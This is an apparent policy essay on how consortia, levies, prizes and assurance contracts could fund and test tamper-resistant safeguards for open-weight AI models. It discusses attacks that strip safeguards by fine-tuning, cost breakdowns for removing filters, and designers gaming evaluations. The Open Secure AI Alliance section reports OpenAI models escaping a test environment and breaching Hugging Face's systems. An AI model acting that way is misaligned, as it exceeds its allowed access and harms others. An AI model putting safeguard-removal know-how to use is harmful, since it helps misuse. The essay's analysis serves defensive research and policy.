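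The cheaper programme turned out to be lucky for its members. Demand for chips fell in 1997, and improvements to existing factories made the new wafers less urgent, so Selete's members were left paying for an expensive facility they didn't yet need. The companies that made the machines fared worse. They carried most of the risk, although the chipmakers had set the timetable. Some had spent $25 million or more on each machine to meet it and ended up worse off than competitors that had ignored it.

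Ham and colleagues warn more generally that an industry-wide plan can lead everyone to invest in the same approach. Filtering is the obvious favourite among tamper-resistant safeguards, and a consortium might spend nearly all its money on it. If filtering then worked poorly in very large models, every member would find out at the same time and have no alternative ready. It would be safer for members to nominate some of the projects, as they do in the Structural Genomics Consortium, and for independent scientists and public funders to choose the rest, which could include ideas that the members think unpromising.

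### Independence from the companies that pay

The AI Safety Fund, which is supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, initially kept its grantmaking somewhat separate from the companies. In its 2024 call for biosecurity research, it described itself as "independent of its funders" and promised not to disqualify proposals for expressing critical views of them. It also required applicants to be eligible under its conflict-of-interest policy.

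The fund's manager at the time was the Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on subjects such as climate, food and public health. In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum called it the fund's "independent administrator". But Meridian ran out of money, and in its closure notice of 12 May 2025 it blamed a decline in available work and the funding environment for American non-profits (Meridian Institute, 2025). It planned to lay off most of its staff and finish winding down by the end of September.

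The Frontier Model Forum, which dates Meridian's announcement to June, then took over. Second-round applicants had submitted proposals by 20 January 2025, so the manager changed while they waited for a decision. The Forum awarded the grants in November.

The Forum is much closer to the companies than Meridian was. Its annual report lists six board members, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum manages the fund, and its board therefore includes employees of all four corporate funders but no one from the philanthropies that also contributed.

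The AI Safety Fund presented this closeness as an advantage, saying in its notice about the change that the Forum had a close connection to leading developers and could align research with "emerging AI safety priorities". The argument has some merit, because the Forum's staff can ask developers which tests they would use and might be able to arrange access to a model that an outside charity couldn't get. Developers may also be more willing to adopt a safeguard if they helped choose the research.

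Continuity also favours the Forum. Meridian was independent of the AI companies, but it depended on other clients, and trouble elsewhere in its business left the fund without a manager. A programme that has to maintain filters and tests for many years needs a more stable manager. The Forum had operating revenue of only $3 million in fiscal 2025, but its members are among the richest companies in the world and have an interest in keeping it going.

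The case against the Forum is that researchers may avoid proposing work that could embarrass its members. Suppose a researcher has found a cheap way to strip the safeguards from a model that a member company released. To fund development of the attack, the researcher would have to apply to an organisation whose board includes an employee of that company. The Forum might well agree, but a researcher who expects to apply again next year may choose a less awkward subject. Nobody else would know, because the original proposal would never have been written.

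The members' commercial interests could also distort what the fund supports, though it's hard to predict how. Members that mainly sell closed models might prefer studies showing how easily people can modify open ones to studies on how to prevent it. Or they might neglect the subject because their own models don't need tamper-resistant safeguards. Members also disagree about open weights. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI signed an industry letter supporting them in July 2026, while Anthropic did not.

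There is no sign that the Frontier Model Forum has used the fund to protect its members. One grant in the second round went to Apollo Research for detecting whether advanced AI agents are scheming, work that could reflect badly on companies that build such agents. But the list of winners is weak evidence about bias, because the fund turned down about nine in ten proposals. The Forum describes the selection as a "rigorous review process" without naming the reviewers. On its current page about the fund, it calls the research independent but doesn't repeat the promise about critics.

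A conflict-of-interest policy probably isn't enough to deal with this. Such policies work well when a reviewer has a personal connection to one applicant, because the reviewer can leave the room, but here the managing organisation's own board has the connection. It would be better for the Forum to handle administration and contact with developers, and for a panel with no employees of member companies to choose the grants. The fund could publish the panel's names after the panel has made its decisions, and write into each grant agreement that researchers may publish results that embarrass a funder. These changes would cost very little and would keep the Forum's advantages.

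### Whom to admit

The Forum's annual report gives three criteria for membership. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have a track record of safety, shown by its documentation, reviews and research, and clearly intend to contribute to the Forum's work.

These are reasonable rules for a club that wants to set a good example, and none of them mentions nationality. But the second is awkward for a consortium concerned with adoption, because it excludes the companies whose practices most need to improve. Adoption is close to a weakest-link good, so a body of only careful developers would have a limited effect. Several of the Forum's members have released open-weight models, but Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not members.

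SEMATECH's history shows that admitting foreign rivals can be hard, but that attitudes can change quickly. When it turned away NEC in 1988, its purpose was to help American firms compete with Japan. By the time federal funding ended in 1996, the government and the members had each put in about $850 million. SEMATECH then had to adjust to the loss of federal money, so it shrank and found new members.

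SEMATECH first opened to foreign companies through a separate project. According to Ham and colleagues, it set up the 300 mm consortium as a subsidiary in 1995 with 13 founding members, including three companies from Europe, three from South Korea and one from Taiwan. In 1998, the remaining foreign members joined a broader programme called International SEMATECH. The small joint project on a shared technical problem had let the companies try working together before they committed to more.

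Some of SEMATECH's former supporters in Washington worried that foreign companies would get knowledge that American taxpayers had paid for. SEMATECH therefore required foreign members to get written permission before using unpublished data from the years of federal funding, and it did not guarantee them the right to license its patents. Even with these limits, no Japanese company joined. Ham and colleagues think that admitting one may well have been politically impossible.

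The Japanese programmes partially admitted foreign companies in two other ways. Samsung joined Selete's wafer project in 1997 as a "client". It sent staff to work there but had no formal say in the research agenda because it wasn't a shareholder. A separate government-funded consortium admitted the Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments. Only one of the consortium's six chip projects had a foreign participant. That project dealt with particle control and cleaning, which was presumably less sensitive than the three projects on printing circuits.

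The American and Japanese wafer consortia stayed separate but shared a standard for wafer carriers. From July 1997, the American-based group and a Japanese industry group also published joint guidance on equipment and factory automation. Both consortia tested machines from suppliers around the world, but sharing the results was harder, partly because their testing methods differed.

American officials would have stronger objections to admitting Chinese AI developers. Axios reports that members of the Trump administration have accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and that the administration was debating how to respond to China's open-weight releases. A member of a safeguards consortium might learn about attacks that also work on American models, or obtain the hazardous documents that a filter removes. If it passed these to a government weapons programme, the consortium would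 make the problem worse.

These are good reasons to restrict some of the material, but not to keep Chinese developers away from all of the work, because those developers most need a filter they are willing to use. The filter from *Deep Ignorance* is already public. A developer able to train a leading model could also build its own classifier, so refusing to share one would only delay it, but there is a danger that without help it might not bother to build one.

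Access alone may not persuade a Chinese company. It might suspect that a filter designed by its American competitors removes useful biology or works badly on Chinese text. It would have more confidence in a filter that its own engineers had helped to test. Its government might also object to it joining an American-led body.

Full membership for Chinese developers looks unlikely for now and probably isn't necessary. A consortium could admit them to work on accidental tampering and on filters for several languages, and keep the hazardous documents and working attacks in a separate project with stricter entry rules. If this proved impossible, a Chinese consortium and a Western one could agree on a common test, as the wafer consortia agreed on carriers. They would have to define the test precisely enough to make their results comparable.

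Public funding makes it harder to admit foreign companies, because governments often want their money to help their own. SEMATECH admitted foreign companies only as its federal funding was ending. IMI avoided this problem by letting American drug companies take part without receiving European public money. A safeguards consortium could likewise let large developers from any country join at their own expense, and spend government funds only on universities, non-profits and small companies in the countries that provided the money.

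### The Open Secure AI Alliance

A much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, focuses on open models. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips, launched it on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open tools for defending software and AI agents. The alliance had more than 120 members by early August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

NVIDIA bases its argument for the Alliance on a recent break-in, in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate, closed AI services refused to help because they couldn't tell its analysts from attackers. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions by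 the intruder.

The Alliance's members include Microsoft, Amazon, Hugging Face, Mistral, Thinking Machines, SpaceX's AI division and many security companies, as well as EleutherAI, which helped produce *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI and Anthropic are not members, nor are Google and Meta under their own names. Z.ai is also missing, even though it made the model that Hugging Face used. So are Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Alliance therefore has many more members than the Forum but doesn't fill the most important gap in the Forum's membership.

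NVIDIA convened the Alliance and announced it without a public charter or an independent board, which raised the question of ownership from the start. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the subject because, as Axios points out, every additional AI model creates demand for its chips. Companies might reasonably hesitate to contribute their work to a group that a powerful supplier controls.

NVIDIA quickly gave up control of the Alliance, which moved on 2 September to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects and had been one of the Alliance's first partners. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the aim was neutral governance for work across many suppliers. The move should reassure potential contributors that no single company can close the project or change its terms. It does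 less to settle who sets priorities, because the companies that assign engineers to open software projects tend to have the most influence over what gets built, whoever formally owns the project.

Tamper resistance is not among the Alliance's announced projects. NVIDIA acknowledges that people can modify open models to remove their guardrails, and calls for strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation. But the contributions it lists mostly protect the system around a model, such as ways to verify an agent's identity, limit what it can access, record what it did and recover from failures. Mistral contributed a classifier for unsafe content, and NVIDIA contributed a program that tests models for weaknesses such as jailbreaks.

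These tools help an organisation that wants its own AI systems to be safe, but an attacker who downloads a model can leave them out. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that too much of the discussion of AI safety has focused on the model alone. That may be true for agents used in business, but tamper resistance is one of the problems where the model itself matters most.

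A contribution from Cognition, which makes coding tools, comes closer. The company released a test of alignment and security risks in models derived from open ones, and NVIDIA says the results show that further training can reduce those risks. The test could help a company that adapts an open model check that it hasn't damaged the safeguards, but it doesn't measure how well they resist an attacker.

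The Alliance could still be a good place for some of this research. NVIDIA wants companies and governments to invest in shared datasets, evaluation frameworks and attack simulators, and a standard set of tampering attacks would fit. Members that oppose restrictions on open models also have a reason to pay for better safeguards, since these would weaken the case for restrictions. But honest testing might show that most current safeguards fail, which would strengthen the case for restrictions, so a group that campaigns for open models should probably not be the only judge of their safety.

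### Who sees a failure first

Consortium members will want to hear about a broken safeguard before the public does, especially if it is their own. The Frontier Model Forum and the Alliance have handled this differently.

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and vulnerabilities, including ways to get past a model's safeguards. That month the Forum also proposed that developers publish some results of biological safety tests, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. This division is sensible for results that could help someone make a weapon. But if only members hear about a new way to remove a safeguard, an outside developer may release a model that is vulnerable to it.

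The Alliance's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would cover more people, with members including developers, their customers, independent researchers and governments. It would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, warn those affected and publish advice based on repeated failures. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to legal and security limits. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped the Linux Foundation draft the proposal.

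SAFE was designed for incidents that somebody notices, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's network. When someone fine-tunes a downloaded model on a private computer, there is usually no log of it and no customer to report it. Reports of a failed safeguard are therefore more likely to come from a researcher who broke it deliberately, and who may depend on the model's developer for a grant or for access to its next model.

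Fixed deadlines would make it harder to withhold evidence that a safeguard can be broken. Suppose a consortium-funded team finds a way to undo a widely used filter for $50. The team could have four business days to tell every developer known to use the filter, including those outside the consortium, and 30 days to publish the kind of attack and its cost. A developer could ask for more time for public safety reasons, but someone other than its fellow members should decide whether to grant it.

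## Measuring whether the money produced anything

Funders may still wonder whether their money did any good, even if a consortium publishes every failure within 30 days. Safeguards are meant to prevent misuse, and nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. Funders have to look for earlier signs of success, such as whether a safeguard survives a test and whether developers use it. Drug research partnerships have the same difficulty and have mostly measured whatever was easiest to count.

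### Outputs, outcomes and impact

De Vrueh and Crommelin (2017), in *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*, separate three kinds of result. Outputs are the things a partnership produces directly, such as data and tools. Outcomes depend on other people using those outputs. Impact is the long-term effect on health and the economy.

| | Protein research | Safeguards research | Can a funder verify it? |
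|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A protein's structure | A filter that passes a test | Yes |
| Outcome | A company designs a drug with it | A developer releases a model protected by it | Partly |
| Impact | Patients live longer | Fewer people are harmed | Rarely |

De Vrueh and Crommelin describe workshops in which experts considered 22 possible measures, using two large drug research partnerships as examples. The experts thought 9 of the 10 output measures were practical, but only 2 of the 12 measures of outcome and impact.

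Impact is especially hard to measure when the harm is rare. Suppose better safeguards halve the yearly chance of a serious biological attack using an open-weight model, from 2% to 1%. The chance of a decade without such an attack would rise from 82% to 90%. A funder who saw no attack in ten years would therefore have almost no evidence about whether the safeguards had worked.

Outcomes are easier to check for open-weight models than for most drug research, because anyone can download a released model and attack it, so a funder doesn't have to rely on the developer's claims. Casper and colleagues describe methods for identifying from the weights alone which models descend from which others. A funder could use these methods to find modified copies of a protected model and test whether they are still protected, but would miss copies that people keep on their own machines.

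The lag between the best closed model and the best unprotected open-weight model would be a more informative measure than the number of developers using a safeguard, which would be misleading because attackers can switch to an unprotected model. If that lag grew from three months to six after a new filter came into use, defenders would have gained time, although the filter might not be the reason.

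### Counting protein structures

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) first set a target its funders could easily check. It would solve 350 human protein structures from an agreed list by mid-2007. The SGC announced its first 50 structures, some of them from the malaria parasite, on budget and two months early (Structural Genomics Consortium, 2005). In March 2007, *Unique public-private research partnership leads world in determining 3D structure of proteins* (Structural Genomics Consortium, 2007) reported the 375th. The SGC finished the first phase with 392 human structures. In the next phase it aimed for 650 and solved 665.

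A structure had to meet minimum standards to count. SGC required X-ray structures of soluble proteins to show detail down to 2.8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). For proteins embedded in cell membranes, which are harder to study, it accepted 4 ångströms. A committee of independent academic scientists judged the quality of the structures.

One of the SGC's standards, a limit on a figure called R-free, is a useful precedent for testing safeguards. Before researchers fit a structure to their X-ray measurements, they set a few of the measurements aside. R-free measures how badly the finished structure predicts these, and the SGC generally required it to be below 30%. A structure that fits only the measurements used to build it will predict the others badly.

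The SGC's scientists could still give up on difficult proteins and reach their total. *High-throughput production of human proteins for crystallization* describes a list of 1,269 human proteins, and the SGC aimed to solve only 15% to 20% of its targets. The SGC partly fixed this in its third phase by asking for five membrane proteins among 200 human proteins, along with 30 chemical probes. A safeguards fund could similarly reserve some milestones for very large models or for safeguards against hacking, so that researchers don't all work on biology safeguards for small models.

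Totals also depend on what one counts. The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) reports more than 4,000 structures and more than 200 chemical probes, while its *Structure Gallery* mentions more than 2,000 proteins. The structure and protein counts are compatible because researchers often solve the same protein several times with different compounds attached. A safeguards consortium could similarly inflate its output by counting one filter in twelve languages as twelve filters.

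A large number of structures doesn't show that anyone found them useful, so the SGC commissioned RAND Europe and Canada's Institute on Governance to investigate further. According to de Vrueh and Crommelin, the evaluators counted 1,195 structures and 452 peer-reviewed papers by 2013. The evaluators also found that the SGC had worked with more than 500 scientists and that over 100 of its staff had moved to other organisations.

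The economic evidence was much weaker. One company that grew out of the SGC's work had raised $15 million. Another estimated that its work on identifying effective antibodies could save $1 billion in research costs, but it had an obvious interest in a large figure. The evaluators acknowledged that they couldn't reliably attribute scientific results to the SGC because so many other people had contributed.

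### What SEMATECH was worth to its members

SEMATECH set technical goals, such as its 1992 goal of shortening the time between new generations of chip technology. Anyone in the industry could measure that interval, but it also depended on the chipmakers' own laboratories and their suppliers, so SEMATECH had much less control over it than the SGC had over the number of structures it solved.

In a 1996 study, Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan tried to measure the benefit in money. They sampled projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993 and asked member companies how much each project had been worth to them. From the answers they calculated an internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate at which an investment equal to the members' costs would have produced the same benefits.

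Flamm and Wang point out that the companies had never tracked these benefits consistently, so their figures are somewhat suspect. Some companies wouldn't guess, and the study counted their unquantified benefits as zero. Link, Teece and Finan therefore thought their estimates were probably too low.

Counting missing answers as zero benefit can understate the return. Suppose three companies each put $1 million into a project, and two years later one reports a benefit of $5 million while the other two decline to answer. The calculated return is 29% a year. If the other two had gained $2 million each, the true return was 73% a year.

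But the estimates could also be too high. A sample of completed projects presumably leaves out any that SEMATECH abandoned, and managers who had argued for joining may have overstated the benefits. These errors may be at least as large as the effect of the zeros.

The study also measured only the return to members, not the return to society. For a safeguards consortium, this would leave out most of the benefit.

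### What would have happened anyway

Measuring a consortium's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. Flamm and Wang note that the American chip industry widely credits SEMATECH with some part in its recovery during the 1990s. But the recovery had other possible causes, and Irwin and Klenow couldn't reliably separate SEMATECH's effect from those by comparing members with non-members, because so few non-members resembled the members.

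Drug research adds long delays. De Vrueh and Crommelin describe an American partnership on Alzheimer's disease that began in 2004, had a total budget of more than $150 million and attracted new partners. By 2017 no drug that altered the course of the disease had succeeded in a trial. The partnership's purpose was to develop better ways of measuring the disease, so this doesn't make it a failure, but a funder who wanted proof of impact would have waited 13 years without getting it.

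A good comparison is possible for a particular safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues attacked both filtered and unfiltered models, so their evidence that filtering works is much better than any evidence that SEMATECH worked.

This still wouldn't show that the consortium deserves the credit, because somebody else might have paid for the same research. A fund could investigate this by drawing lots among proposals that its reviewers rate about equally, and later comparing the winners with the losers. But the samples would be small. Suppose a fund draws 11 winners from 22 proposals, and its money raises a project's chance of success from 30% to 60%. On average, about seven winners and three losers would succeed, a difference that luck could easily produce. Some of the losers would also find money elsewhere.

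A funder can therefore expect good evidence about whether a safeguard works, some evidence about whether developers use it, and very little about whether it would have existed without the funding. This makes testing the safeguard itself especially important.

### The designers' tests and everyone else's

Casper and colleagues report that safeguard designers often claim their safeguards can resist hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other people have run the tests, the best safeguards have resisted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even methods designed specifically to resist tampering have done no better.

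The size of this gap is uncertain because examples and steps are different units, and a training step usually uses several examples. With 16 examples per step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples, which is within the range the designers claim. Hossain and colleagues, citing the same review, give both figures in steps, which would make the gap much larger. Casper also co-wrote that paper, so steps may be the intended unit for both figures in the review. Hossain and colleagues also note that other researchers have overturned conclusions about tamper resistance that came from unreliable tests.

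Designers can get flattering results without being dishonest if they try too few versions of an attack. Suppose each combination of settings has an independent 5% chance of breaking a safeguard. A designer who tries five combinations has a 77% chance of seeing them all fail and concluding that the safeguard holds. An outsider who tries 40 has an 87% chance of breaking it.

Payment would make this worse. If a fund offered $1 million for a safeguard that resisted 5,000 steps, a team would have a strong reason to stop looking for better attacks once its safeguard reached 5,000. The fund should therefore use the team's own results to decide what to test, and pay only on second-party test results.

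### What a milestone should specify

The cost of removing a safeguard has three parts:

cost of removal = hazardous text + expert time + computing

The contract should apply this to the cheapest attack that works. But a single total could mislead, because the first attacker can pay for the text and the expert time and then share the text and the working code, so later attackers would pay only for the computing. The table compares two hypothetical safeguards.

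| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| Expert time | $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Computing | $50 | $20,000 |
| Cost to the first attacker | $38,050 | $30,000 |
| Cost to later attackers | $50 | $20,000 |

Safeguard A looks better in total, but B would be far more useful once somebody had broken both. A contract should set a separate limit for each part of the cost. For a filter that keeps hazardous biology out of a large model, the terms might look like this:

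| Term | Possible level |
|---|---|
| Hazardous text | Testers receive 300 million suitable tokens |
| Expert time | Two engineers for four weeks, with the best AI agents available |
| Computing | Up to $10,000 for any one attack |
| Hazardous knowledge | Tampering restores at most a quarter of what the filter removed |
| Usefulness | At most 2% below an unfiltered model on each of several general tests |
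| Secrecy | The designers see neither the attacks nor the final questions |
| Retests | After one year and two years, with new attacks |

If an unfiltered model scored 65% on the hazardous questions and the filtered one scored 25%, the filtered model would be allowed to score at most 35% after tampering. Giving the testers the text makes the test deliberately harsh, since a real attacker might struggle to find it. The fund could separately ask someone to estimate how long collecting the text would take, but a high estimate should not make up for a weak test result.

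It isn't known whether the filter from *Deep Ignorance* would withstand a $10,000 attack. It withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but that attack would cost about $50, and $10,000 would pay for one 200 times as long. A fund might reasonably start with a lower spending limit for attacks and raise it in later rounds.

Retests are necessary because a safeguard that has passed can become nearly worthless overnight if someone finds a better attack, unlike a protein structure, which stays correct when someone invents a better microscope. Keeping the computing limit at $10,000 also allows for falling costs. If the cost of an attack fell by a factor of four each year, the testers could do 16 times as much fine-tuning for the same money at the second retest. The fund could hold back part of the payment until that retest.

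Thorough tests are expensive. The search by Hossain and colleagues took 360 runs per model, which would cost $18,000 at $50 a run. For a model with 700 billion weights, each run might cost $5,000, bringing the total to $1.8 million. Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know which attacks are necessary for a good test. Until they do, a fund could run the full search on small models and try only the most damaging attacks on large ones.

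### Safe but useless

A milestone that measured only harm could reward a safeguard that no developer would use. Suppose a fund had promised to pay for any method that lowered TamperBench's worst-case harm score by 0.10. TAR would have earned the money with its reduction of 0.12, even though it cut the model's general knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18. The contract's 2% limit would have disqualified TAR for that 60% loss.

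TamperBench's usefulness rule only excludes attacks that ruin the model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the rule and looked only for the highest harm score, full fine-tuning cut one Qwen model's general knowledge score from 59% to 18%. The rule compares a tampered model with the same model before tampering, so it can't detect damage that the safeguard has already done. A contract therefore needs separate limits on how much usefulness the model can lose to the attack and to the safeguard.

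The contract should also test harmless biology separately from general knowledge, which the TamperBench toolkit can already do. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered the general knowledge score by at least a tenth, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell by as much. But a filter's side effects may be narrower. If it removes too much harmless biology, the model may become useless to a drug company while its general score hardly changes.

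Harm scores also vary between tests. When tampering raised the main score that Hossain and colleagues used, three other scores tended to rise too, but the correlations were only 0.54 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. If a fund based its payments on any one score, the payments would partly reflect the quirks of that test.

### Designing for the test

An obvious objection to paying for scores is that researchers will design safeguards for the test instead of for real attackers. The TamperBench results are good evidence that this can happen even without payment. The safeguards that did well against a weak attack had settings chosen to withstand that attack. When Hossain and colleagues used a strong attack instead, every model scored at least 0.82 for harm, so those settings gave almost no protection against it.

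Secret attacks help for the same reason R-free does, but they gradually stop being secret if designers can keep trying. If a bad safeguard has a 10% chance of passing by luck and its designers submit ten slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. A fund should limit the number of attempts. Until it replaces the attacks, it should tell designers only whether they passed.

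Testers need an incentive too. A tester on a fixed fee may try only a few routine attacks, so the fund could pay a bonus for breaking a safeguard. The fund can confirm a reported break by running the attack again, but it can't easily tell whether a tester who failed tried hard. One solution is to include a model whose safeguard the fund already knows how to break, without telling the testers which one it is. If they can't break that safeguard either, their failure to break the new one is only weak evidence that it works.

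Developers could still game a common test, but paying without one doesn't avoid the problem. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of standard tests already encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Without an agreed test, a designer can choose only attacks that the safeguard withstands.

The retests can also use attacks found by people the fund didn't hire, since anyone can attack a protected model once its developer has released it. If someone finds a method that costs less than the limit, the safeguard should fail its next retest, even if the official testers missed it.

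## Ways to raise the money

Good milestones can keep a fund from paying for safeguards that don't work, but the fund still needs money. Developers could contribute voluntarily, a government could require them to, or a law could make safeguards valuable enough for developers to pay for the research themselves. A method that raises money for discovering safeguards may do little to maintain shared tests or to get developers to use the results.

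If the five developers in the earlier example split the cost of the $10 million research programme, each pays $2 million and receives $4 million in benefits, but each would rather let the others pay.

### Dues with public matching money

In the simplest arrangement, members pay yearly dues to a consortium and a government adds a fixed share, as the American government did when it paid half of SEMATECH's budget. Matching makes free riding less damaging but doesn't end it. If the programme costs 10 and each developer gains 4 from it, three developers must split the cost for each to profit. If the government pays half, two are enough, but a developer acting alone would still spend 5 to gain 4. The government would have to pay more than 60% before any developer would cover the rest alone, and even then each would prefer that another paid.

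The benefit to the public is a better reason for matching. Suppose the research is worth 20 to the developers and 30 to the public, so the developers get 40% of the total benefit. If the government pays 60% of the cost and the developers pay 40%, a consortium that considers only its members will approve the programme whenever the total benefit exceeds the cost. For example, the developers would turn down a version costing 25 if they had to fund it alone, but with matching they pay 10 for research worth 20 to them.

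The share a government should pay differs between projects, though. Developers and their customers get much of the benefit from work on accidental tampering, while strangers get most of the benefit from work on deliberate misuse. A flat match of one half would probably be too high for the first kind of work and too low for the second. A government could offer 20% for accidental tampering and 90% for misuse, but members would then have a reason to describe everything as work on misuse, so somebody independent would have to classify the projects.

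If members pay their dues by cutting their own research, as SEMATECH's may have done, the government's contribution is the only new money.

Membership dues are a good way to fund shared tests, because the tests require staff and new attacks every year. Dues do little to increase adoption of safeguards, since a developer that doesn't want them can choose not to join.

### A compulsory levy

Developers cannot opt out of a levy. If a government charged each of the five developers 2, it could pay for the programme, and each developer would still gain 2 overall.

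Farmers have a similar problem, because a better way to control a pest helps every grower, including those who didn't pay for the research. Australia charges compulsory levies on produce such as grain and wool. The government passes the money to research corporations and matches their research spending, generally up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. An industry producing A$10 billion a year can get up to A$50 million in matching money.

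Levies can lose the support of the people who pay them. In 2021, British growers of potatoes and other horticultural crops voted to end their levies, and the government abolished them. AI developers would probably be quicker to vote against a levy for safeguards, because it would mostly benefit other people. To keep the money coming, a government would have to set the rate itself, although it could still let developers advise on the research.

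Whoever sets the levy would also have to decide what to charge for. A levy on revenue would raise little from a company that gives its models away. A levy on training costs would raise money from such a company, and the rate could be low. A 1% charge on ten training runs of $100 million each would raise $10 million, nearly as much as the AI Safety Fund has raised in total. But companies would have to report their training costs honestly, and they regard these as sensitive.

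Foreign developers wouldn't pay either charge unless they did business in the country. The government could instead charge companies that run models for customers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how American companies, from Amazon to the specialist firm Together AI, can offer Chinese open-weight models on their own servers. A levy on this business would raise some money from the use of Chinese models, but none from people who download and run the models themselves.

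A levy could also increase adoption if the government rebated some of the money to developers that protect their models. In the earlier example, the method was free, but applying it cost four developers 1 each and cost the fifth 5. Each would have received a benefit of 4 only if all five applied it, and none did. With a rebate of 1.5, each of the first four would gain by applying the method whatever the others did. The fifth could then count on them to apply it, so it would spend 5 and receive 5.5, which is the benefit of 4 plus the rebate.

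The levy would have to raise 17.5 to cover the research and the rebates, which is 3.5 from each of the five developers. Four developers would be 1 better off than with no programme, and the fifth would be 3 worse off. The fifth would therefore have good reason to lobby against the levy. The government would also need a reliable test to avoid paying rebates for useless safeguards.

### Pledges that bind only if everyone pledges

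In an assurance contract, each participant promises to pay only if the total reaches a target. Many crowdfunding sites work this way. Suppose each of the five developers pledges 2, and nobody pays unless all five pledge. A developer no longer risks spending money on a programme that never happens, and it can't free ride, because the programme needs its pledge.

However, Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, showed that this may not be enough. If a developer expects one of the others to refuse, its own pledge makes no difference, so it might as well refuse too. Five developers can pledge or refuse in 32 combinations. In 27 of these, no developer would gain by changing only its own decision, but just one of the 27 funds the programme. If pledging costs even a little, such as in lawyers' fees, a developer that expects the fundraising to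 fail is better off refusing.

Tabarrok's solution was to pay a bonus to those who pledge if the group misses its target. Suppose a sponsor promises a bonus of 0.5 to each developer that pledges. The table shows one developer's net gain.

| Other developers who pledge | Pledging, no bonus | Pledging, with bonus | Not pledging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With the bonus, each developer does better by pledging in both rows, so all five should pledge and the sponsor should never have to pay. At worst, four developers pledge and the sponsor owes $2 million, so a charity could start a $10 million programme by risking that amount.

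Tabarrok imagined the sponsor as a business that would charge each participant just under 4 and keep the profit, until competition pushed the price down towards 2. In *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), he presents the refund bonus as a challenge to Samuelson, who concluded that no decentralised system of prices could supply the right amount of a public good.

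Researchers have tried the bonus only on a small scale. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, gave groups of ten students two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for each project. Each student could pledge any amount and would receive 20 to 100 experimental dollars if the project succeeded. Every project was worth at least 469 to its group, but without a bonus the students funded only 43.5% of them.

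Cason and colleagues report that 60.5% of projects were funded when the sponsor offered a bonus of 20% of the amount pledged, paid only if the project failed. When only pledges from the first minute earned the bonus, 67.0% were funded, though the difference between the two schemes could be due to chance. Based on the average pledges they report, the sponsor paid about 21 per project attempted with the ordinary bonus and 13 with the early one, which is low for projects costing 300.

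Five companies with lawyers might behave differently from students. The sponsor also has to know roughly what the programme is worth to each company. If it were worth only 1.5 to each, four could pledge in order to collect the bonus while the fifth refused, leaving the sponsor owing 2 in bonuses with no programme. Tabarrok also considered cases where the sponsor doesn't know the participants' valuations. In one example with a large group and widely spread valuations, the contract succeeded only half the time. When most valuations were close to the average, it succeeded more than 99% of the time.

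A more serious problem for safeguards research is that the threat to cancel isn't very credible, as with the all-or-nothing agreement described earlier. The sponsor would have to cancel a worthwhile programme, which a charity that wants the research done would be reluctant to do. A developer that expects the other four to pay in a second campaign will therefore refuse to pay in the first.

This problem is smaller when the contract covers adoption of the safeguards. Suppose the five developers agree to protect their next models, at a cost of 1 each, but the deal is cancelled if any of them refuses. If one does refuse, the others gain nothing by going ahead without it, so nobody can hope to benefit from a second round. The contract also removes the fear of being the only one to pay for protection, which prevented adoption when every developer's costs were low. In reality, partial adoption has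 some value, so the threat to cancel would be weaker.

A developer wouldn't sign a contract against releasing unprotected models if signing would cost it more than it gained, and American developers would need legal advice before agreeing on what they may release. The contract would be hard to enforce abroad, but each developer could leave a deposit with a neutral body and forfeit the money if it released an unprotected model. Outsiders could check the safeguards by attacking the models.

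### Prizes

A prize goes to whoever first meets a stated goal. The sponsor doesn't have to guess which team will succeed, and pays nothing if they all fail. Prizes suit discovery because only one team needs to succeed. The sponsor can also require the winner to publish the method. People who don't work for a developer can compete, which matters because a developer may prefer that nobody find a safeguard it would then have to use.

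In 1714, the British Parliament offered a prize of up to £20,000 for a way of finding longitude at sea. John Harrison built clocks that could do it, then spent years arguing with officials about whether the clocks met the prize's terms. A prize for tamper resistance would need the kind of precise milestone described earlier, and even then the winning safeguard might fail a year later.

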